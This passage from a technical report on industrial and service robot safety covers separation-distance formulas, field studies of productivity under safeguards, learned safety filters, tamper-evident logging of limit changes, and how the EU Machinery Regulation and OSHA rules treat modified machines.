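S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + v_r t_s / 2 + C

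Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system needs to react and t_s the time the robot then needs to stop. The allowance C covers measurement error and the distance a body part, such as an outstretched arm, can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and allowances of 0.3 metres.

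| | Robot at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 0.25 m/s, stops in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Required distance | 1.19 m | 0.66 m |

More than half of the 1.19 metres is distance the person covers, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it travels. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 26 centimetres. Faster electronics or stronger brakes therefore let a robot work closer to people with the same protection.

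A fixed slow speed also wastes output that the formula would allow. Suppose a worker spends 70% of the shift more than 1.19 metres from the robot, 20% between 0.66 and 1.19 metres, and 10% closer. A robot that stops when the worker is closer than 0.66 metres produces 75% of its full output if it switches between the two speeds, and 22.5% if it moves only at 0.25 metres per second. Both approaches meet the formula at every moment. A robot that adjusts its speed continuously produces even more. With the worker 0.9 metres away and the same braking as the fast robot, it could move at about 0.65 metres per second.

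### What factories and laboratories have measured

The simplest safety zones always assume the robot's longest stopping time, even when the arm is barely moving. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) compared such zones with a controller that continuously calculates how fast the arm could stop from its current position and speed, within the limits of its motors. Twenty-seven volunteers walked along set paths that repeatedly took them into the arm's workspace. The calculated zones cut the total task time by 60.7%. A simpler version, which tries a list of stopping times and uses the first one the arm can achieve, cut it by 53%.

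All three versions assumed the same walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so none of this gain came from assuming that people walk more slowly. But the volunteers kept walking into the workspace on purpose, and a robot that people seldom approach has much less lost time to recover.

Depth cameras can also detect which part of the body is nearest. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used this to slow a robot arm near people to a speed at which contact would stay within the force limits for the nearest body part. The arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. It finished up to 35% sooner than at a fixed slow speed, and about 15% sooner than with a laser scanner.

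Only one person took part, in one task. In some poses the software failed to detect a human body, and a robot won't slow down for someone it hasn't detected. Processing delays also accounted for up to 1.4 metres of the required distance. The method still outperformed the scanner, and faster computers might increase the gain.

A robot maker has reported similar results. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that solders cables into electric motors at a factory of their employer, the Korean company Neuromeka. The robot worked without a fence for just over five hours. A laser sensor scanned the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network detected whether anything had entered a stop zone or the slow-down zone around it.

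The researchers recorded the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the recordings with different safeguards. Compared with a robot that never slowed for anyone, production took an estimated 9% longer with the three-dimensional monitor, 11% longer with a stop zone that grew and shrank with the arm's speed, and 23% longer with an immediate stop at a fixed distance.

The best evidence from production comes from Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA. They start from the fact that a large protective field lets the robot move fast, but people who are only walking past keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small field avoids those stops but makes the robot move more slowly. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

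Their camera recorded people's movements around two working robot cells over several shifts. Software then replayed the movements against each field size that satisfied the formula, counted the stops each would have caused, and compared the time lost to stops with the time lost to lower speed. In one cell it recommended shortening the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. With the braking and allowances of the example above, that would lower the permitted speed from about 1.6 to 1.3 metres per second, but a slower robot can produce more if it stops less often. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

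The camera only produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed. It had no part in stopping the robot, so a detection error could make the advice wrong but could not by itself cause a collision. Two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data. Like the other teams, they were testing their own method.

Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company willing to take part. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to change a safety set-up that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers cite a survey of German integrators in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. The procedure makes improving a limit as tedious as loosening one. The researchers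 suggest choosing the field while planning the cell.

Predicting where a person will go could shrink the distance further. If software predicts that a worker will not approach, the 0.64 metres allowed for the worker's travel can be left out, and the fast robot needs only 0.55 metres. But if the prediction is wrong and the worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the two together cover 0.89 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the distance allowed. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) combines short-term prediction with power and force limiting, in case the robot fails to avoid a collision. That backup works only at speeds where contact is harmless, which limits how much time prediction can save.

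### Telling people from vehicles

Driverless vehicles deliver parts in many factories, and an ordinary sensor slows the robot for them as if they were people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, proposed leaving the person's travel out of the separation distance calculation when the approaching object is a machine. By their calculation, an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second would then need about 1.5 metres of separation instead of 3.5. They didn't measure the effect on output.

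One system used small thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles, treating anything warmer than 24°C as human. If a vehicle's motor is warm, the robot slows down unnecessarily and the factory loses a few seconds. Mistaking a person for a vehicle is far worse, because the robot then ignores someone walking towards it.

The wide-angle camera could not tell a person from an empty room at 2.5 metres or more. The narrow-angle camera worked at 4 metres but covered about a third of the angle, so a factory would need several. Clothing hides body heat, and a person could be walking behind the vehicle. The rule is also unsafe when detection fails, because a camera that detects no heat for any reason reports a machine. It would be safer to treat everything as a person unless it is identified as something else, for example by a vehicle's transmitted position or a printed code, both of which the paper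 lists as alternatives.

### Setup, faults and restarts

People most often defeat safeguards during setup and fault clearing, when they often have to reach into the machine. The German incentive matrix gives its worst rating to any task that no operating mode permits. A safe mode for these jobs combines low speed with an enabling device, a control the worker has to hold for the machine to move.

The two measures depend on each other. If a worker needs half a second to notice that something is wrong and let go, then with the reaction and stopping times above, the arm moves another 16 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second, but 75 centimetres at 1 metre per second. The worker has a fair chance of avoiding the arm at the lower speed and very little chance at the higher one. Low speed also delays this work little, since workers spend much of the time looking and adjusting.

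It is better still if nobody has to enter the robot's work area. During the Neuromeka run, a jam in the solder feeder stopped production once, and an operator twice forgot to load cables. The company later added software that checks for eight kinds of fault. If a cable doesn't fit, the robot discards it and tries another. If a cable is missing, the robot stops, and fixing this takes about 16 seconds. In tests the software caught nearly all missing cables but only 78% of soldering failures, so people will still have to intervene.

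Restarting also causes delays. The Neuromeka robot slowed or paused when workers came to load parts and resumed by itself when they left, while a light on the table showed its mode. Workers came every 12 to 15 minutes, or 32 to 40 times in an eight-hour shift. If each visit ended with a 15-second manual restart, the robot would lose 8 to 10 minutes, about 2% of the shift. Passers-by could cause much longer delays, because they have no reason to press a restart button and the robot would stand still until somebody noticed.

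Automatic restart is safe only if the sensors cover every place where a person could be. A worker who crouches behind a fixture to pick up a screw may be hidden from the sensors, and the robot would then start moving right next to them. If a cell has blind spots, a restart button outside it is worth the delay, provided the person pressing it can see the whole cell.

### Training a policy together with its filter

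Learned policies lose time for a different reason. A filter added after training keeps interrupting a policy that was trained without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* first trained a filter for a four-legged robot against a simulated opponent that tried to make it fail. The researchers then trained the policy with the filter switched on, so that it learned from the result of every override how to do its job without triggering them.

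The task was a game in which two robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, the policy won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90%. The researchers also trained four policies with other safety methods. Adding the same filter after training made these policies safer, but it changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, and none reached 57%.

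The drop in wins from adding a filter after training was clearer in a second game, with one attacker and one defender. The best of the four other policies won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and it was no safer. The policy that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. How much the filter reduced wins seems to have depended largely on whether the policy had learned to work with it.

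The robot then played a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender, and succeeded in 70% of trials. It broke a safety rule in two attacks and one defence. This was a hard test, because the person's top speed averaged more than 2 metres per second, faster than the walking speed in the formula. But the filter is itself learned and comes with no guarantee, and three violations in 20 trials would be far too many in a kitchen.

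This kind of training reduces the pressure to loosen a filter, because owners have little to complain about when a policy rarely triggers overrides. The filter is just as necessary as before, since a misbehaving planner can send the policy into situations its training never covered. The training also makes the filter harder to change. If a manufacturer tightens the filter after an accident, the policy will again encounter unfamiliar interruptions and may need retraining.

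### More than one way out

A filter is also too strict if it has only one fallback. If that fallback is to stop, the filter must reject every motion from which the robot could not stop in time, even when the robot could easily step aside. Path-consistent braking has this weakness with stationary obstacles. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a collection of fallbacks, such as stopping, reversing and moving in various directions. At each step the filter simulates all of them for the next few seconds and discards those that would end in a collision. From the rest, it picks the one that leaves the robot the widest choice of motions, then changes the planned motion only as much as that fallback requires.

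In the most demanding simulation, a delivery robot shared a hospital corridor with 50 walking people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, so neither stopping nor retreating worked for long. The new filter's options included moving into a nearby room until they had passed. The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs failed because the robot collided, had no permitted motion or, in the hospital, ran out of time.

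| Simulation | New filter | Best filter with one fallback | Older filter with several fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Car meeting obstacles on black ice | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Drone in a crowded warehouse | 0 | 68 | 85 |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles | 0 | 1 | 84 |

Having more fallbacks was not enough by itself. The older filter also had several, but it always chose the one that changed the current command least. In the corridor, this probably kept the robot on its route until it was too late to leave it. A filter that hardly interferes now may therefore have to interfere much more a few seconds later, or fail.

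The researchers designed the tests so that conditions changed in ways that could defeat a single fallback, which favored the new filter. Even so, one well-chosen fallback did almost as well in the last simulation. The only test among people used a small wheeled robot, three pedestrians and a motion-capture system that tracked everyone's position. The safety check covers only the next few seconds. A lasting guarantee requires fallbacks that provably end in a safe state, and surroundings that don't change in ways the proof doesn't cover.

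### Where the recovered margin goes

Better sensing removes some delays but adds ways for the system to fail. A laser scanner can stop a robot without recognising a person, while a neural network can miss someone because of their pose or an obstruction. Neither Bricher and Müller's system nor Neuromeka's monitor has safety certification. Certification takes time and money, and a small firm may find a fence cheaper.

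Manufacturers and factories may also use the recovered margin to run robots faster. If a better sensor cuts the allowances in the first example from 0.3 to 0.2 metres, the factory can keep the robot at 1 metre per second and let people come 10 centimetres closer, or keep the distance at 1.19 metres and run the robot at 1.11 metres per second. The faster robot has about 24% more kinetic energy, so it would hit harder if the sensor missed somebody.

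The Neuromeka robot had already used some of its margin in this way. Near people it ran at 70% of its normal speed. A collision at that speed would stay within the energy limits the researchers used for the hands, arms and chest, but would reach 2.7 times the limit for the face. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the arm works below 1.2 metres, but a worker bending down to look at a motor could put their face at that height. Kim and colleagues calculate that about 43% of normal speed would also meet the face limit. Slowing the robot to that speed would mean changing one setting, with no retraining, but would lose some of the time the monitor had saved.

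## What makes a safety limit hard to loosen unnoticed?

Neuromeka could make its soldering robot safe for a worker's face by lowering one speed setting, but anyone with the same access could raise it again. Engineers can restrict that access and record each change. On present robots, these measures restrain workers and attackers fairly well, but few restrain the manufacturer, which can use one update to loosen the limits on every robot it has sold. An EU law that applies from 20 January 2027 will require machines to keep evidence of changes to their safety software and settings, including changes by the manufacturer.

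### What each measure stops

A password on the safety settings stops a production worker who doesn't know it, but not the integrator, who normally sets it. It stops the owner only while the integrator keeps it secret, and it may not stop a capable planner if it is stored in a file the planner can read.

A checksum can reveal that a setting has changed since the last inspection, but it doesn't prevent the change. The inspector still has to find out which setting changed, in which direction and why. The recorded checksum also has to be kept where the people who change the settings can't alter it, or they could replace it with the new one.

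A separate safety controller is the main protection against the planner. The planner sends proposed motions to the controller but can't write to its settings, so neither a manipulated instruction nor an intruder who takes over only the main computer can change the limits. The controller's inputs must also be separate from the planner. If the controller relies on the planner's software to locate people, a misbehaving planner can get around the limits without changing them by reporting that the room is empty. Integrators and manufacturers can still change the limits with the controller's own configuration tool.

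Someone who can change only a robot's software can't loosen limits set by its motors and gearing. Suppose a motor turns at most 3,000 times a minute, and gears reduce this by a factor of 100 before it swings an arm 0.8 metres long. The motor can't drive the tip faster than about 2.5 metres per second, whatever the planner commands. Gears with a factor of 200 halve that speed, but the arm then pushes about twice as hard, which is worse for someone pinned against a wall. Weak motors also limit force, but then the robot can't carry heavy shopping. However, many supposed motor limits are only numbers in the software of the motor's drive unit, which an update can change.

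Signed software stops people from replacing the robot's program, as hackers did with drones. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the robot runs only versions with a valid signature. The manufacturer's own updates always pass this check. The settings need their own protection, because a genuine program will still run with a dangerous clearance value.

A change log can record the old value, the new value, the time and the account that made the change. An intervention log can record each motion the filter rejected and what the robot did instead. To expose tampering, each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, so that editing an old entry invalidates every later code. The manufacturer could still hide an edit by recalculating the later codes, unless the robot regularly sends its latest code to somebody else, such as the owner or an insurer.

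| Does it prevent a change to the limit? | Worker | Integrator | Owner | Remote attacker | Planner | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | No | If kept secret | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Separate controller | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Motors and gearing | Yes | Unless they replace parts | Unless they replace parts | Yes | Yes | Yes, after sale |
| Signed software | Program only | Program only | Program only | Program only | Program only | No |
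| Checksum or log | No, but reveals it | No, but reveals it | No, but reveals it | No, but may reveal it | No, but may reveal it | Only reveals it if others hold a copy |

The last column matters most because the owner of one robot could not notice a small rise in risk that would injure many people across a fleet. Suppose an update raises the risk of injury from one to two per million hours of operation. Someone who runs one robot for 2,000 hours a year would expect one extra injury in 500 years. Across 50,000 such robots, the update would injure 100 more people a year.

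### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Its text, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains several rules that bear on loosening:

- Manufacturers must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and must prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.
- Guards must not be easy to bypass, and must obstruct the view as little as possible and leave room for essential work.
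- The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether "legitimate or illegitimate".
- The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.

The rule on evidence closes much of the gap left by permitted changes. An integrator may reduce a clearance within the allowed range, but the change must still leave evidence.

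The rule on settings is harder to apply, because almost any reduction in clearance adds some risk and the Regulation gives no figure for how much is too much. In practice, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the whole range that a customer can select, so a manufacturer whose menu goes up to 1 metre per second near people can't easily claim that it was responsible only for the 0.5 metres per second set at shipping. An integrator that assembles a robot cell, or a factory that builds one for its own use, usually counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine.

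The machine must keep its record of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see that record. If someone loosens a filter in March 2027 and the robot hurts a person in June 2033, the machine may no longer hold its record of the change.

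Control systems that learn or adapt must allow recording of how their safety software reached its decisions, and keep the data for one year. This is the closest thing to a legal requirement for an intervention log. It is unclear whether the rule covers a conventional filter placed beneath a learned planner, which is the most sensible way to contain such a planner.

Authorities can detect a weak factory default more easily than anyone else, but only if they ask the manufacturer for documentation or code. Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

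The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) may not cover the robots for which strict filters matter most. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The text leaves unclear whether a humanoid that loads the washing machine is also an appliance, and its maker might well argue that it is. The Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. Companies may show noncompliant robots at trade fairs if they post a sign making this clear and protect spectators.

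### When the rules take effect

IBF Solutions reports that a correction moved the changeover from 14 to 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before that date can still be sold after it, so factories will have robots without these logs for many years.

Manufacturers have tried to delay the EU Machinery Regulation's requirements on evidence and security. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), from the European machine tool association CECIMO, warns that overlap with other new EU laws may lead companies to interpret the requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations behind the request want to wait until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. They put the cost of compliance at over €1 million for each platform architecture.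 The European Trade Union Confederation opposes any delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access have been known since the 2006 directive and that companies which haven't prepared by now wouldn't use the extra time.

The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that in April the Commission foresaw no delay. In July the EU changed how its AI rules apply to machines, but the January 2027 date stayed the same. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that requirements for high-risk AI will move into the Machinery Regulation through a further act, due by 2 August 2028.

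The industry has reason to complain that the technical standard is missing. EN 50742, which will specify how to meet the rules on evidence and protection, was still in its final vote in early October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The draft standard calls for authentication before anyone changes safety-relevant settings, and for machines that start only signed software. Logs have to be readable, or in a format documented well enough for outsiders to decode. Where digital records aren't practical, a physical seal can serve as evidence.

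The standard deals mainly with interference from outside the manufacturer. CENELEC's December 2025 draft doesn't address the user's role or external services, which would include a manufacturer's update server, though it covers the machine's connections to those services. The standard can therefore help a robot confirm that an update is genuine, but it doesn't cover whether the update weakens the filter.

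### Who answers for a modified machine?

Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes it necessary to add either a guard or device that requires changes to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Repairs that don't affect compliance are exempt.

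Suppose a factory uses a workaround to run an unfenced cobot at 1,000 millimetres per second when its maker allows 250. If the higher speed can be made safe only by a scanner wired into the safety controller, the change is substantial, whether or not the factory installs the scanner. If a plain fixed fence would be enough, the change probably isn't substantial, because the control system doesn't have to be modified. If the maker's own menu offers 1,000, the change was foreseen and so isn't substantial.

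Owners who modify their own machines for private use are exempt altogether. That is reasonable for someone with a home workshop, but the exemption also covers a parent who disables a kitchen robot's filter, even though doing so also endangers children and visitors.

A manufacturer's update can also fall outside the definition, since the manufacturer planned it. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. An unforeseen update that weakens a filter could still breach the safety requirements, and a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots don't comply must correct or recall them. But the manufacturer usually decides whether they comply.

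Learned safety filters get more outside scrutiny than hand-written ones. The Regulation puts machine-learning systems that perform safety functions in a category that always requires assessment by an independent *notified body*. Under the usual procedure, the manufacturer also needs that body's approval for later design changes that could affect compliance. A robot with a learned planner and a hand-written filter can avoid this category, because classification depends only on the part that performs the safety function.

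In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer. OSHA's general guarding rule requires employers to protect people near a machine with barriers, electronic devices or other means. If a worker has to remove or bypass a guard to service a machine, a separate rule normally requires the worker to shut off the power and lock it off. Minor jobs during production are exempt from this second rule if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. The exemption would cover clearing many of the jams that lead people to defeat interlocks. Neither rule requires a factory to log a change in a robot's speed limit. OSHA could fine the factory if the change left a hazard unguarded, but an inspector would first have to find out about the change.

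### Has any of this reduced defeat?

No study appears to have measured whether passwords, signed software or logs make people defeat or loosen safeguards less often. According to DGUV, the law has obliged both manufacturers and operators since the 2006 study to remove incentives for defeat and to prevent it, yet safety experts in every industry still report defeated safeguards. Most respondents to DGUV's later survey thought the problem had shrunk, but they couldn't say whether the law was the reason.

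The EU's new evidence rule may at least let researchers compare a robot's settings at installation with those two years later, which none of the cobot studies did. They would need the owners' cooperation, because the rule reserves the five-year record for the authorities.

### A procedure for changing a limit

Locks alone can backfire. Coptersafe's founder began selling drone modifications after DJI's no-fly zones blocked flights that local officials had approved. A robot owner who can't reduce a margin by 10 centimetres can put tape over a sensor, which removes the protection altogether. In a hypothetical group of 100 owners who find a margin too wide, 60 might reduce it slightly if it were adjustable, while 10 might blind the sensor if the margin were locked. The lock would then do more harm if blinding a sensor adds over six times as much risk as slightly reducing the margin, which is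 quite likely.

Owners also have good reasons to adapt machines that may outlast their manufacturers. IBF Solutions notes that machines often stay in use for 20 years or more. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, there may be nobody who can sign a software repair. One solution is to sign and lock only the safety filter, leave the rest of the robot open, and have a trusted third party hold a copy of the signing key.

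A workable procedure would let people change limits within a range that the manufacturer has tested, but would require more for loosening a limit than for tightening it. Loosening would require a recorded reason, a named person and a new risk assessment that includes a test with deliberately dangerous commands. Tightening would require only a log entry and a check that the change creates no new hazard. At present, both can trigger the same paperwork. A temporary change, for example to move a wide load, could expire at the end of the shift, much as speed assistance in European cars turns back on the next time the car starts.

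The intervention log would give early warning of a problem. If a filter normally intervenes 150 times a week and the interventions are independent of each other, chance alone would seldom push the count above about 175, so a higher count probably means that something has changed. A new shelf may be forcing people to walk past the robot, in which case the shelf should be moved. The planner may also have started to malfunction, and loosening the filter would then be dangerous. A sudden fall in the count should also be investigated, because a covered sensor or an unrecorded change could cause it.

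Twenty robots that each log 30 interventions per shift, working three shifts, generate 1,800 entries a day. Nobody will read these line by line, so the software has to reduce them to a few rates per task. Someone still has to act on the result. Half of the respondents to DGUV's survey knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and those superiors would have learned nothing new from a log. Logs also record how people move and work. Employees may reasonably object if managers use them to judge performance, and a household may not want its logs to leave the house.

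Fleet-wide updates need review by someone other than the manufacturer. Releasing an update to a few robots first is sensible, but it can't show whether the risk has doubled from one to two injuries per million hours. If 1% of a fleet of 50,000 gets the update, those 500 robots will run for a million hours in a year, and the difference between one injury and two could easily be due to chance. The reviewer should therefore run the same set of dangerous commands through the filter before and after the update and publish both results.

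Updates that make a filter stricter should go out immediately, because waiting for the review would leave people exposed to a known danger. The manufacturer would have to decide whether each update makes the filter stricter, which isn't always obvious with walking robots. For example, a humanoid that stops sooner when someone approaches may also fall more often.
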